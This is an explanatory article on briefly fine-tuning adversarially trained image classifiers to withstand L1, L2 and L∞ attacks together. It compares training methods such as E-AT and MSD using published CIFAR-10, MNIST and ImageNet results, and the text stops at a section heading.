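# Fast fine-tuning of adversarially trained classifiers to a new threat model

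## Threat models, adversarial training and the measurement of robustness

An image classifier is a function, now usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Someone who can probe the network can make it return the wrong label by altering a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. The defence that has worked best is to train the network on altered pictures, but this is slow and protects mainly against the kind of alteration used in training. Fine-tuning is a faster way to extend the protection. It takes a classifier that already resists one kind of alteration (the starting model) and continues its training for one to ten epochs, or passes through the training data, with the new kind of alteration included.

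### What an attacker may change

A claim that a classifier is robust means little without a threat model, which is the set of changes an attacker may make to an input. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) represents it as the set of all valid images z whose distance from the original image x is at most some radius ε. An image z in this set is an adversarial example if the classifier labels x correctly but gives z a different label.

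The distance is usually an Lp norm. An image is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Each image in CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and three channels, so 3,072 numbers. Let δ be the list of changes to those numbers. The L∞ norm of δ is the largest absolute change to any one number, the L2 norm is its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares), and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. An Lp ball of radius ε contains every δ whose Lp norm is at most ε.

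Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models*, the central study of brief fine-tuning, use these radii:

| Dataset | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 2 | 255 |

ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks typically take its images as input at 224 × 224 pixels. The fractions have a denominator of 255 because ordinary image files store each brightness value as a whole number from 0 to 255.

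The three CIFAR-10 balls allow very different changes, and none contains another. Under L∞, the attacker may change all 3,072 numbers by up to eight brightness levels each. Under L1, the attacker may flip twelve numbers from 0 to 1, or change every number by about one level. The L2 radius allows a change of half the full range to a single number, or a little over two levels to every number. Changing every number by the full L∞ limit gives an L1 norm of about 96, which is eight times the L1 limit. Flipping a single number uses a twelfth of the L1 limit but is about 32 times the L∞ limit.

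These radii are conventions, and some papers use others. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) uses 4/255 for L∞ and 2000/255 (about 7.8) for L1 on CIFAR-10, which makes both attacks weaker than those in the table. Percentages from different papers are comparable only if the radii match.

### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. Adversarial training lowers the loss on inputs that an attack has first perturbed, within the threat model, to raise it. In symbols:

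$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

Here f is the network with weights θ, each x is a training image with label y, Δ is the threat model and ℒ is the loss. Madry and colleagues gave adversarial training this form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the permitted change to each image that most increases the loss at the current weights, and the trainer then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so in practice trainers approximate the solution with an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD).

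One training step with a k-step attack runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of images (128 in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Croce and Hein) and give each one an initial δ, either zero or a random point in the ball.
2. Run the network forwards on the perturbed images to get the loss, then backwards to get the gradient of the loss with respect to every input number. The weights stay fixed.
3. Move δ in the direction that raises the loss fastest for the chosen norm. For L∞, every number moves by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. For L2, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a set length. For L1, the textbook step changes only the single number with the largest gradient, which is far too slow, so practical attacks spread the step over many numbers with large gradients.
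4. Project the result. If δ has left the ball, replace it with the nearest point inside, and keep the image's numbers between 0 and 1.
5. After k rounds of steps 2 to 4, run the network forwards and backwards once more on the attacked images, this time for the gradient with respect to the weights, and update the weights.

The attack on the next batch then targets the updated network, so adversarial training differs from adding a fixed set of altered images to the dataset.

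Danskin's theorem is the reason to expect step 5 to lower the worst-case loss, even though changing the weights also changes which δ is worst. The theorem states that, under suitable conditions, the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the loss at the δ where the maximum occurs. One can therefore find the worst δ and hold it fixed while differentiating. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, point out that the theorem does not strictly apply here, because PGD only approximates the maximum. The method still works well in practice if the training attack is reasonably strong. If the attack is weak, the network may end up resisting only that attack.

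Adversarial training takes more compute than ordinary training because each step needs more passes through the network. An ordinary step needs one forward and one backward pass. A ten-step attack adds ten of each, which makes the adversarial step roughly eleven times the work. The true factor is a bit lower, since the attack's backward passes can skip the gradients of the weights. Running a separate ten-step attack in each of the three norms raises the count to 31 passes of each kind. Croce and Hein train their smaller CIFAR-10 networks from scratch for 80 epochs, which for a single norm is equivalent to about 880 ordinary epochs, while three epochs of fine-tuning are equivalent to about 33 ordinary epochs.

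### Clean, robust and union accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after the strongest attack tried within one threat model. An image that the classifier mislabels before any attack counts as a failure in both.

When there are several threat models, one can report the average of the robust accuracies or the union accuracy, which is the share of test images that withstand every attack in the stated set of threat models. Union accuracy measures robustness to an attacker who picks whichever norm works best on each image. Tramèr and Boneh prefer it from a security point of view, and this seems right, since a real attacker has no reason to stick to one norm.

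Union accuracy can be lower than the robust accuracy in every single norm. Suppose a classifier labels four clean images correctly, with these results under attack:

| Image | L∞ | L2 | L1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | withstands | withstands | withstands | yes |
| B | fails | withstands | withstands | no |
| C | withstands | fails | withstands | no |
| D | withstands | withstands | fails | no |
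| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% |

If attacks in three norms each fool a different quarter of the images, a classifier's average accuracy is 75%, but an attacker who can choose the norm succeeds on three images out of four. The gap is rarely this large in real classifiers, because different attacks often fool the same images. When Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against both L∞ and L1 attacks, its average accuracy was 64.1% and its union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under both attacks, was 61.1%. They inferred that most images are either robust to both attacks or robust to neither.

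Even union accuracy doesn't cover an attacker who combines perturbation types on one image. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network against both L∞ noise and small rotations and shifts. Its union accuracy was 65.7%, but its accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attacker could combine a weaker version of each.

### Robust in one norm, fragile in another

Croce and Hein adversarially trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, on CIFAR-10 only against L∞. Its clean accuracy is 83.7%, and its robust accuracy is 48.1% in L∞, 59.8% in L2 and 7.7% in L1. The union accuracy is also 7.7%, so it is determined entirely by the L1 attack. Tests in L∞ and L2 alone would have made the classifier look reasonably robust. The L1 failure is the problem that fine-tuning has to solve, and a few epochs can repair most of it.

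Two studies from 2019 had already documented this sort of poor transfer. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, each against one type of attack at one maximum size, and then tested every network against 32 attacks of five types: the three Lp norms, changes to the image's JPEG representation, and elastic deformations that shift pixels. Robustness to elastic deformation transferred badly, as training against larger deformations generally raised accuracy against large elastic attacks and lowered it against everything else. Transfer between norms was also uneven. Compared with L∞ training, L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy against L∞ attacks and higher accuracy against all the other types. Kang and colleagues used a wide range of sizes because, if each type is tested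 at a single badly chosen size, one can look stronger than another only because of that choice.

Tramèr and Boneh measured the same effect on CIFAR-10 at their smaller radii. Their L∞-trained network reached 71.0% robust accuracy against L∞ attacks but only 16.4% against the union of L∞ and L1 attacks.

Tramèr and Boneh also offered a theory of why it happens, using an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1. One input feature is strong: it equals the correct class most of the time. Many other features are weak, each noisy and only slightly correlated with the correct class. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is robust to small L∞ changes, which barely alter that feature, but an L1 attacker can concentrate the entire allowed change on it. If a classifier instead sums the weak features, an L1 attacker needs a large change to reverse the total, but an L∞ attacker can do so by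 changing every weak feature slightly. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for suitable radii, no classifier on this task can average better than 50% accuracy across the two attacks, which is what always answering +1 would achieve.

The conflict between robustness to the two attacks is milder for photographs than in this task. The network trained on both attacks reached 61.1% union accuracy, compared with a best possible 66.2% if there were no trade-off. This 5.1-point loss is real, but far from the impossibility in the theorem. If the conflict were nearly that severe, a few epochs of fine-tuning could hardly help.

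### Why weak attacks flatter a classifier

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is only an upper bound on a classifier's true robust accuracy. If the attack fails on an image, either no adversarial example exists within the ball or the attack wasn't good enough to find one. A poor attack therefore makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

Croce and Hein traced much of the trouble with plain PGD to its fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy. If the step size is badly chosen, the attack gets stuck at a mediocre loss however many steps it takes. Cross-entropy causes trouble when a network is extremely confident, because the gradient of the loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of the network's decisions.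 On one published CIFAR-10 defence, dividing the scores by a constant turned an ineffective PGD attack into a much more accurate test of robustness.

Auto-PGD (APGD) is a replacement for PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the radius of the perturbation ball so that it can explore the whole ball. At scheduled checkpoints, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point found so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stalled. The user chooses only the number of steps. APGD can also use a different loss, which divides the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the wrong classes by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall, so rescaling the scores does not change the loss.

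AutoAttack is a standard ensemble of four attacks: APGD with each of the two losses; FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label; and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and so can succeed where gradients are misleading. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 classifiers the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They proposed it as a minimum test for new defences, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still uses it and describes it as a popular benchmark.

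*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) showed that earlier L1 versions of PGD mishandled the limits on pixel values. They projected the perturbation δ onto the L1 ball and then clipped the pixel values to [0, 1], which left part of the allowed perturbation unused. For example, if two pixel values are 0.9 and 0.5, the L1 radius is 0.6, and a gradient step would move them to 1.5 and 0.8, the old method ends at 1.0 and 0.65, a total change of 0.25. Projecting onto both constraints at once gives 1.0 and 0.8, a total change of 0.4, which is still within the radius. The paper used this projection in a new attack, L1-APGD, which also adapts how many values it changes per step, and found that earlier work had overestimated L1 robustness.

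For their fine-tuning experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Croce and Hein run only the two APGD attacks in each norm, because they had already found the pair accurate on adversarially trained networks and had very large networks to test in three norms. Maini and colleagues had reported a union accuracy of 47.0% for a CIFAR-10 network trained with multi steepest descent (MSD), which picks the worst norm at each attack step. The two APGD attacks alone lowered this to 41.4%.

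Maini and colleagues used an L∞ radius of 0.03, slightly below 8/255, so part of the fall in L∞ accuracy from 48.0% to 43.1% may reflect the larger radius rather than the better attack. The L1 radius was 12 in both tests, and accuracy fell from 53.0% to 46.5%. The L2 radius was also unchanged, and accuracy hardly changed (64.3% and 64.5%).

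## Choosing which attack to train on in each batch

Adversarial training against a single norm involves solving one inner maximization for each image. Training a classifier to withstand L1, L2 and L∞ attacks involves three, so the trainer must decide how many to solve on each batch and which perturbed images to use for the weight update. Running all three attacks every time roughly triples the computation. The methods SAT, AVG, MAX, MSD and E-AT make this decision differently, and each can train a network from scratch or fine-tune an existing one.

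### SAT, AVG, MAX and MSD

Below, B_p is the ball of permitted perturbations in norm p, with a separate radius for each p. The other notation is unchanged.

Tramèr and Boneh proposed the two most direct methods. MAX runs a separate attack in each norm, keeps the perturbation with the highest loss for each image, and trains on that one alone:

$$\max_{p \in \{1,2,\infty\}} \; \max_{\delta \in B_p} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

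If each attack finds the true maximum in its own ball, this is exactly the worst-case loss over the union. AVG runs the same three attacks but trains on all three results:

$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{p \in \{1,2,\infty\}} \; \max_{\delta \in B_p} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

The argument for AVG is that MAX discards two of every three perturbations it computes, which is wasteful when all three have nearly equal losses.

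Maini and colleagues objected that three separate attacks make no use of each other's room to move. Their method, MSD, runs one combined attack. At each step it computes the gradient once and forms three candidates: an L∞ step, an L2 step and an L1 step, each projected onto its own ball. The candidate with the highest loss becomes the new perturbation. In symbols, with v_p for the step in norm p and P for the projection:

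$$\delta_p^{(t+1)} = P_{B_p}\big(\delta^{(t)} + v_p(\delta^{(t)})\big), \qquad \delta^{(t+1)} = \arg\max_{\delta_p^{(t+1)}} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_p^{(t+1)}),\, y\big)$$

The perturbation can therefore move from one ball to another during the attack, but some moves are undesirable because they shrink it so much. For instance, if δ changes every number in a CIFAR-10 image by the full L∞ limit, projecting it onto the L1 ball shrinks every change to an eighth of its size. The three candidates share one backward pass, but each needs its own forward pass, so training takes about twice as much computation as single-norm training.

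SAT, which Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs the least compute of the four. It picks one of the three norms at random for each batch and runs only the attack for that norm. If the three norms are equally likely, the expected loss is the same as for AVG, so SAT amounts to a noisier AVG that uses about a third of the compute.

| Method | Attacks per batch | What the weight update uses |
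|---|---|---|
| SAT | 1, in a random norm out of three | The attacked batch |
| AVG | 3 | All three attacked copies of each image |
| MAX | 3 | The copy of each image with the highest loss |
| MSD | 1, with three candidate steps at each iteration | The result of the combined attack |
| E-AT | 1, in L1 or L∞ | The attacked batch |

Maini and colleagues reported a large advantage for MSD. On CIFAR-10, its union accuracy was 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for AVG and 34.9% for MAX. On MNIST (images of handwritten digits), it was 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for MAX and 34.9% for AVG. They also found MSD much easier to tune. In their search over training settings on MNIST, about 40% of the MSD runs passed 50% union accuracy, while only 10% of the MAX runs passed even 40%.

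Croce and Hein (2022) did not reproduce the advantage on CIFAR-10 when they trained a ResNet-18 from scratch with their own implementations and used stronger test attacks. MAX reached 44.0%, MSD 43.9% and AVG 40.1%. Much of the original gap seems to have come from tuning, and some from the weaker attacks in the original evaluation.

### E-AT and its sampling rule

E-AT (Extreme norm Adversarial Training) is Croce and Hein's own method. Like SAT, it runs one attack per batch, but it never uses L2, and it chooses between L1 and L∞ according to how badly the network is currently doing against each. One epoch runs as follows:

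1. Reset two running averages, err₁ and err∞. They track the robust error in L1 and in L∞, which is the share of attacked training images that the network misclassifies.
2. For the next batch, choose the L1 attack with the probability given below, and otherwise choose L∞.
3. Run the chosen attack on the whole batch (ten steps of APGD on CIFAR-10).
4. Add the error on this attacked batch to the running average for the chosen norm.
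5. Update the weights on the attacked images, and return to step 2.

$$P(\text{L1}) = \frac{\text{err}_1}{\text{err}_1 + \text{err}_\infty}$$

The bookkeeping requires no extra attacks, because training already generates the attacked images. The rule trains more on the norm where the classifier is least robust, because that norm largely determines union accuracy.

The L∞-trained ResNet-18 from the previous section starts with robust test errors of 92.3% in L1 and 51.9% in L∞. These would give an L1 batch a probability of 92.3 / (92.3 + 51.9), or about 0.64. E-AT uses errors on training batches, so the true starting value will differ a little. The probability falls as the L1 error falls. After three epochs of E-AT, the test errors are 51.3% in L1 and 55.7% in L∞, which would give L1 a probability of 0.48.

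This correction is mild, because even if a network failed on every L1 image and only half of the L∞ images, a third of the batches would still go to L∞.

### Why E-AT can skip L2

Croce and Hein justify leaving out L2 with a geometric argument from an earlier paper they wrote on provable robustness. Without that argument, the omission looks risky, because the union includes an L2 ball that neither of the other balls contains.

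Suppose first that all one knows is that a classifier withstands every perturbation in the L1 ball and every perturbation in the L∞ ball. The guaranteed L2 robustness is then the radius of the largest L2 ball that fits inside the union of the two. For an input with d numbers, that radius is

$$\sqrt{\epsilon_\infty^2 + \frac{(\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}}$$

On CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and the usual radii of 12 for L1 and 8/255 for L∞, the formula gives 0.218. Croce and Hein use a slightly looser upper bound, which gives 0.219. The perturbation that sets this limit changes one pixel value by just over eight brightness levels, which takes it out of the L∞ ball, and every other value by about one level, which takes it out of the L1 ball. Its Euclidean length is only about 0.22, so the guarantee covers less than half of the L2 threat model's radius of 0.5.

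The guarantee is much stronger if the classifier is affine, meaning that its decision depends on a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The guarantee then covers the convex hull of the union of the two balls, which is the set of all weighted averages of their points. If δ is a weighted average of an L1 perturbation and an L∞ perturbation, its effect on an affine score is the same weighted average of their effects. So if neither perturbation pushes the score across the decision boundary, δ can't either.

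The L2 radius that follows takes only a few lines to derive. Let w be the vector of weights and m the amount by which the score must fall before the label changes. An L1 attacker does best to spend everything on the number with the largest weight, so the score falls by at most ε₁·max|wᵢ|. An L∞ attacker moves every number and gets at most ε∞·Σ|wᵢ|. If the classifier withstands both, neither quantity exceeds m, and therefore

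$$\|w\|_2^2 = \sum_i w_i^2 \;\le\; \max_i |w_i| \cdot \sum_i |w_i| \;\le\; \frac{m}{\epsilon_1}\cdot\frac{m}{\epsilon_\infty}$$

An L2 attacker with radius ε₂ lowers the score by at most ε₂ times the Euclidean length of w. The attacker therefore cannot change the label when ε₂ is below √(ε₁ε∞), which is 0.6136 on CIFAR-10.

Croce and Hein's theorem gives the exact radius of the largest L2 ball inside the hull:

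$$\epsilon_2 = \frac{\epsilon_1}{\sqrt{\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty - \alpha + \alpha^2}}$$

Here α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. The ratio is 382.5, so α is 0.5, the square root is about 19.55 and the radius is about 0.614. The paper gives 0.6178, which doesn't match its own formula, but the error is harmless since both values are well above 0.5. ImageNet has no such margin, because the radii of 255 and 4/255 give a hull radius almost exactly equal to the tested L2 radius of 2.

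For a deep network, all this is a conjecture. A network with ReLU activations is piecewise affine, meaning it divides the input space into regions and applies a different affine function in each. The line between an L1 perturbation and an L∞ perturbation may cross many of these regions, so the network could classify both ends correctly but misclassify a point between them. Croce and Hein's ResNet-18 isn't piecewise affine, because it uses softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU. They offer the theorem as a rule of thumb for such networks and recommend E-AT only when the hull radius is larger than the target L2 radius.

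### Does the prediction hold for real networks?

Tramèr and Boneh had already tested something close to this. They used the same hull argument to prove that a linear classifier that withstands the union of two Lp balls also withstands mixtures of the two attacks. They then tried such mixtures on their CIFAR-10 network trained against both L∞ and L1, and its accuracy fell from 61.1% on the union to 58.0%, a loss of 31 images out of 1,000. This loss is small, though a truly linear classifier would have lost none. They also found settings of their artificial two-class task in which a non-linear classifier can withstand the union but no classifier can withstand the mixtures, so the hull argument can fail.

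To test the prediction, Croce and Hein fine-tuned the L∞-trained ResNet-18 for three epochs with several pairs of L1 and L∞ radii that had the same product ε₁ε∞. This kept the hull radius nearly constant, while the radius guaranteed by the union alone rose from 0.13 (with radii of 6 and 16/255) to a little over 0.4 (with 24 and 4/255). They measured L2 robustness with FAB, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation and so gives accuracy at every radius. The curves were similar for all the pairs, with small drops where clean accuracy was lower. If only the union mattered, one would expect the curves to differ much more.

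This is good evidence that the union radius is the wrong guide, but weaker evidence for the exact hull radius, because the experiment did not vary it.

In an affine classifier with these radii, the L2 ball lies inside the hull, so an L2 attack can never do more damage than the stronger of the other two. Croce and Hein also recorded how often each norm produced the highest loss while they trained a ResNet-18 with MAX, and how often MSD took a step in each norm. Both methods chose L∞ most often, L1 three to four times less often, and L2 almost never. About a third of the attack computation in MAX therefore goes into L2 perturbations that are hardly ever used to update the weights.

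The results are similar when training from scratch. E-AT reached 66.4% robust accuracy in L2 without training on L2 attacks. MAX and MSD, which do train on L2 attacks, reached 66.0% and 65.9%, and a network trained only against L2 reached 68.7%. However, an L2 radius of 0.5 isn't a severe test, since training against L1 alone gave 64.9%.

MNIST is harder for E-AT. The customary radii are 0.3 for L∞, 2 for L2 and 10 for L1. The hull radius is only about 1.7, below the L2 radius, so one would expect E-AT to be weak in L2. When trained from scratch, it averaged 56.4% accuracy in L2, compared with 65.7% for SAT, which does train on L2 attacks. Union accuracy was 50.6% for E-AT and 53.9% for SAT. E-AT's union accuracy also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points, and its best run (54.4%) came close to SAT's best (55.3%).

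Both methods still did better than the MNIST networks that Maini and colleagues released. Under the full AutoAttack, their MSD network fell to 48.7% union accuracy, and their AVG and MAX networks to 21.1% and 20.3%. Robustness on MNIST is easy to overestimate because networks trained against L∞ attacks tend to learn filters that ignore small pixel values. Most MNIST pixels are black, so an L1 or L2 attack often gets a zero gradient at those pixels, even where a large change would fool the network.

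If the hull radius is too small, one can enlarge the balls used in training. Croce and Hein took an MNIST network trained against L2 and fine-tuned it with E-AT at radii of 0.33 and 14, which raises the predicted L2 radius to 2.16. After five epochs, union accuracy averaged 56.2%, higher than with SAT from scratch. The larger radii are probably not the only reason. The network's accuracy in L2 fell from 70.7% before fine-tuning to 67.8% after three epochs and 65.9% after five, so part of its L2 robustness may have survived from the original training. Training from scratch with the larger radii lowered union accuracy.

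### When the radii change

Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, tested E-AT at radii where the hull argument gives no guarantee. RAMP is their own training method, which adds a loss that makes the network's predictions under two attacks more similar. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with various radii and obtained these results for E-AT, with the hull radii computed from the formula above.

| L∞ radius | L2 radius | L1 radius | Hull radius | L∞ acc. | L2 acc. | L1 acc. | Union |
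|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.25 | 12 | 0.61 | 44.2% | 75.3% | 47.2% | 41.4% |
| 8/255 | 0.75 | 12 | 0.61 | 43.5% | 58.1% | 46.5% | 40.4% |
| 8/255 | 1.0 | 12 | 0.61 | 41.0% | 49.0% | 51.6% | 40.2% |
| 8/255 | 1.5 | 12 | 0.61 | 42.8% | 31.5% | 52.4% | 31.5% |
| 4/255 | 0.5 | 12 | 0.43 | 61.4% | 67.9% | 57.6% | 56.8% |
| 2/255 | 0.5 | 12 | 0.31 | 74.8% | 66.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |

The failure occurs at an L2 radius of 1.5, where E-AT's union accuracy dropped to 31.5%. This equals its L2 accuracy, so the L2 attacks alone determine the union figure. MAX, which also trains on L2 attacks, reached 36.6% at the same radii, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 74.8% compared with 80.2% for E-AT. The gap in union accuracy was wider when Jiang and Singh trained from scratch, with E-AT at 25.5% and MAX at 35.6%.

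A radius of 1.5 is about two and a half times the hull radius, so Croce and Hein's own condition rules out E-AT here. Adding L2 attacks makes more sense than enlarging the training balls, as they did on MNIST. Raising the hull radius to 1.5 would require multiplying ε₁ε∞ by six, for example with an L∞ radius of nearly 20/255 and an L1 radius of 29.

The condition also seems stricter than necessary. Union accuracy stays near 40% at L2 radii of 0.75 and 1.0, which exceed the hull radius, because L2 is still not the weakest norm. Skipping L2 lowers union accuracy only if some images withstand L1 and L∞ attacks but fail against L2, and there are evidently few such images at these radii.

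With the L∞ radius cut to 2/255, E-AT reached 66.7% accuracy in L2, slightly more than MAX's 66.2%, even though the hull radius is only 0.31. Its union accuracy was lower than MAX's, at 57.9% against 60.0%, but for both methods this equals the L1 accuracy, so the shortfall was in a norm that E-AT does train on. The sampling rule may be partly responsible, because at the final error rates it would still give L∞ more than a third of the batches, although the classifier is by then most robust to L∞ attacks.

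These figures need some caution. E-AT doesn't use the L2 radius in training, so the first four rows of the table should be four runs of the same recipe, scored at different L2 radii. Yet their L1 accuracy ranges from 46.5% to 52.4%. Croce and Hein found a standard deviation of only 0.5 points across five runs of E-AT, so either some training setting changed between the rows or the runs vary more than that figure suggests. The five-point deficit at an L2 radius of 1.5 is probably real, because it doubles when training from scratch. The two-point deficit at an L∞ radius of 2/255 is less certain.

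### The five methods after three epochs

Croce and Hein compared all five methods at the standard radii by fine-tuning the L∞-trained ResNet-18 for three epochs with each method, using five random seeds per method. The table gives means in per cent, with standard deviations for union accuracy.

| Method | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 83.7 | 48.1 | 59.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
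| SAT | 83.5 | 43.5 | 68.0 | 47.4 | 41.0 ± 0.3 |
| AVG | 84.2 | 43.3 | 68.4 | 46.9 | 40.6 ± 0.4 |
| MAX | 82.2 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 46.1 | 42.2 ± 0.6 |
| MSD | 82.2 | 44.9 | 67.1 | 47.2 | 42.6 ± 0.2 |
| E-AT | 82.7 | 44.3 | 68.1 | 48.7 | 42.2 ± 0.8 |

(Jiang and Singh reprint this comparison but list the starting model's union accuracy as 38.5%. That is its average over the three norms.)

Fine-tuning matters much more than the choice of method. Every method raises union accuracy by more than 32 points, and only two points separate the best from the worst. With five runs each, the 0.4-point gap between MSD and E-AT is about what chance would produce. The 1.2-point gap between E-AT and SAT is roughly three standard errors, so it is less likely to be due to chance. SAT and AVG are nearly level, as expected if SAT approximates AVG with less computation.

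MAX and MSD keep the most L∞ accuracy, while SAT and AVG keep the most clean accuracy. This is consistent with how MAX and MSD weight L∞ most heavily, the norm that limits union accuracy after fine-tuning, while AVG weights all norms equally. E-AT's L∞ accuracy is in between, and its L1 accuracy is the highest.

Croce and Hein trained SAT and E-AT with APGD, but AVG, MAX and MSD with ordinary PGD and an older L1 attack, which could slightly favour E-AT over those three methods. This difference doesn't affect the comparison between SAT and E-AT. E-AT is clearly faster to train than MAX and MSD, since each epoch takes about as long as an epoch of single-norm training.

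The adaptive sampling rule contributes little. A version of E-AT that chose L1 or L∞ with equal probability reached the same 42.2% union accuracy from this starting model. The rule favours L1 at first, but L1 accuracy recovers quickly under either scheme, and L∞ accuracy then limits union accuracy. The rule did slightly better than equal sampling (40.3% compared with 39.6%) when starting from a network trained against L1, where it trains on L∞ more often from the outset. Croce and Hein suspect that extra L∞ training matters most because L∞ is the hardest norm on CIFAR-10. They saw the rule's largest benefit, 46.4% compared with 45.1%, when they trained a larger WideResNet-28-10 network from scratch.

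On ImageNet, Croce and Hein compared only SAT and E-AT, because the other methods needed too much computation. They fine-tuned two ResNet-50 networks for a single epoch, one already trained against L∞ attacks and the other against L2 attacks.

| Starting model | Method | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞-trained | none | 62.9% | 29.8% | 17.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞-trained | SAT | 59.4% | 26.5% | 38.8% | 21.1% | 19.4% |
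| L∞-trained | E-AT | 58.0% | 27.3% | 41.1% | 24.0% | 21.7% |
| L2-trained | none | 58.7% | 25.0% | 40.5% | 14.0% | 13.5% |
| L2-trained | SAT | 57.7% | 25.9% | 41.6% | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| L2-trained | E-AT | 56.7% | 26.7% | 41.0% | 25.4% | 23.1% |

With either starting model, E-AT gains about two points of union accuracy over SAT and loses about a point of clean accuracy. L1 is the weakest norm on ImageNet, and E-AT trains on it in at least half of its batches, compared with a third for SAT. This plausibly explains the gain, since training lasts only one epoch. E-AT also needs somewhat more computation here, because the L1 attack on ImageNet takes 15 steps and the others take five. The L2 results give the hull argument some support, because E-AT does about as well in L2 as SAT from one starting model and better from the other, even though the hull radius leaves no margin on ImageNet.

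Croce and Hein report no repeated runs for ImageNet, and the absolute numbers depend on the set-up. Jiang and Singh also fine-tuned the same L∞-trained ResNet-50 with E-AT for one epoch, but they used different training settings and evaluated with the full AutoAttack. They measured a union accuracy of 17.8%, compared with Croce and Hein's 21.7%. Most of the difference was in L1 accuracy, which was 18.8% instead of 24.0%. The difference in union accuracy is larger than the gap Croce and Hein found between SAT and E-AT, and Jiang and Singh don't report a comparison of those two methods on ImageNet.

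## How the starting model affects the result

The five methods ended within two points of each other when they all started from the same L∞-trained ResNet-18. Changing the starting model can matter much more. After three epochs of E-AT, a network originally trained only on clean images has a union accuracy about eleven points lower than the L∞-trained one. Among networks that are already robust, the norm used in the original training matters less, and the best norm to start from depends on the dataset and the radii.

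### L∞, L2 and L1 starts on CIFAR-10

Croce and Hein repeated the three-epoch experiment with two more ResNet-18 networks, one trained against L2 and one against L1. The table gives the results for E-AT in per cent. The "after" rows are means over five random seeds.

| Original norm | Stage | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | before | 83.7 | 48.1 | 59.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
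| L∞ | after | 82.7 | 44.3 | 68.1 | 48.7 | 42.2 ± 0.8 |
| L2 | before | 88.2 | 29.8 | 68.6 | 27.5 | 23.1 |
| L2 | after | 85.8 | 40.7 | 69.5 | 49.5 | 39.4 ± 0.7 |
| L1 | before | 87.1 | 22.0 | 64.8 | 60.3 | 22.0 |
| L1 | after | 83.6 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 55.3 | 40.3 ± 0.3 |

E-AT reaches 42.4% union accuracy from random weights in 80 epochs. All three networks come within about three points of that after three epochs of fine-tuning, and the L∞-trained one matches it. Starting from an L∞-trained network can therefore avoid nearly all of the multi-norm training. The saving is largest when that network already exists, as with the many robust classifiers that researchers have published, because otherwise it must be trained first.

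The union accuracy of the starting model is a bad guide to the result. The L∞ network starts lowest and ends highest, the L2 network starts highest and ends lowest, and the L1 network is in between both times. The same order of results (L∞, then L1, then L2) appears with all five methods:

| Method | From L∞ | From L1 | From L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 41.0% | 38.2% | 37.2% |
| AVG | 40.6% | 38.5% | 36.8% |
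| MAX | 42.2% | 41.5% | 40.0% |
| MSD | 42.6% | 41.5% | 39.0% |
| E-AT | 42.2% | 40.3% | 39.4% |

With E-AT, the 1.9-point gap between the L∞ and L1 starts is about five standard errors, so the fine-tuning seed is very unlikely to explain it. However, each norm has only one starting network, and results also vary between runs of the original training. When Croce and Hein trained three ResNet-18 networks against L2 from scratch, their union accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The 0.9-point gap between the L1 and L2 starts could easily be due to which networks were used.

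The best starting model may depend on which measure matters most. The L2 start has 3.1 points more clean accuracy than the L∞ start, but 2.8 points less union accuracy. The L1 start has the highest average over the three norms, at 54.6%, compared with 53.7% for L∞ and 53.3% for L2.

### Why the hardest norm is a good place to start

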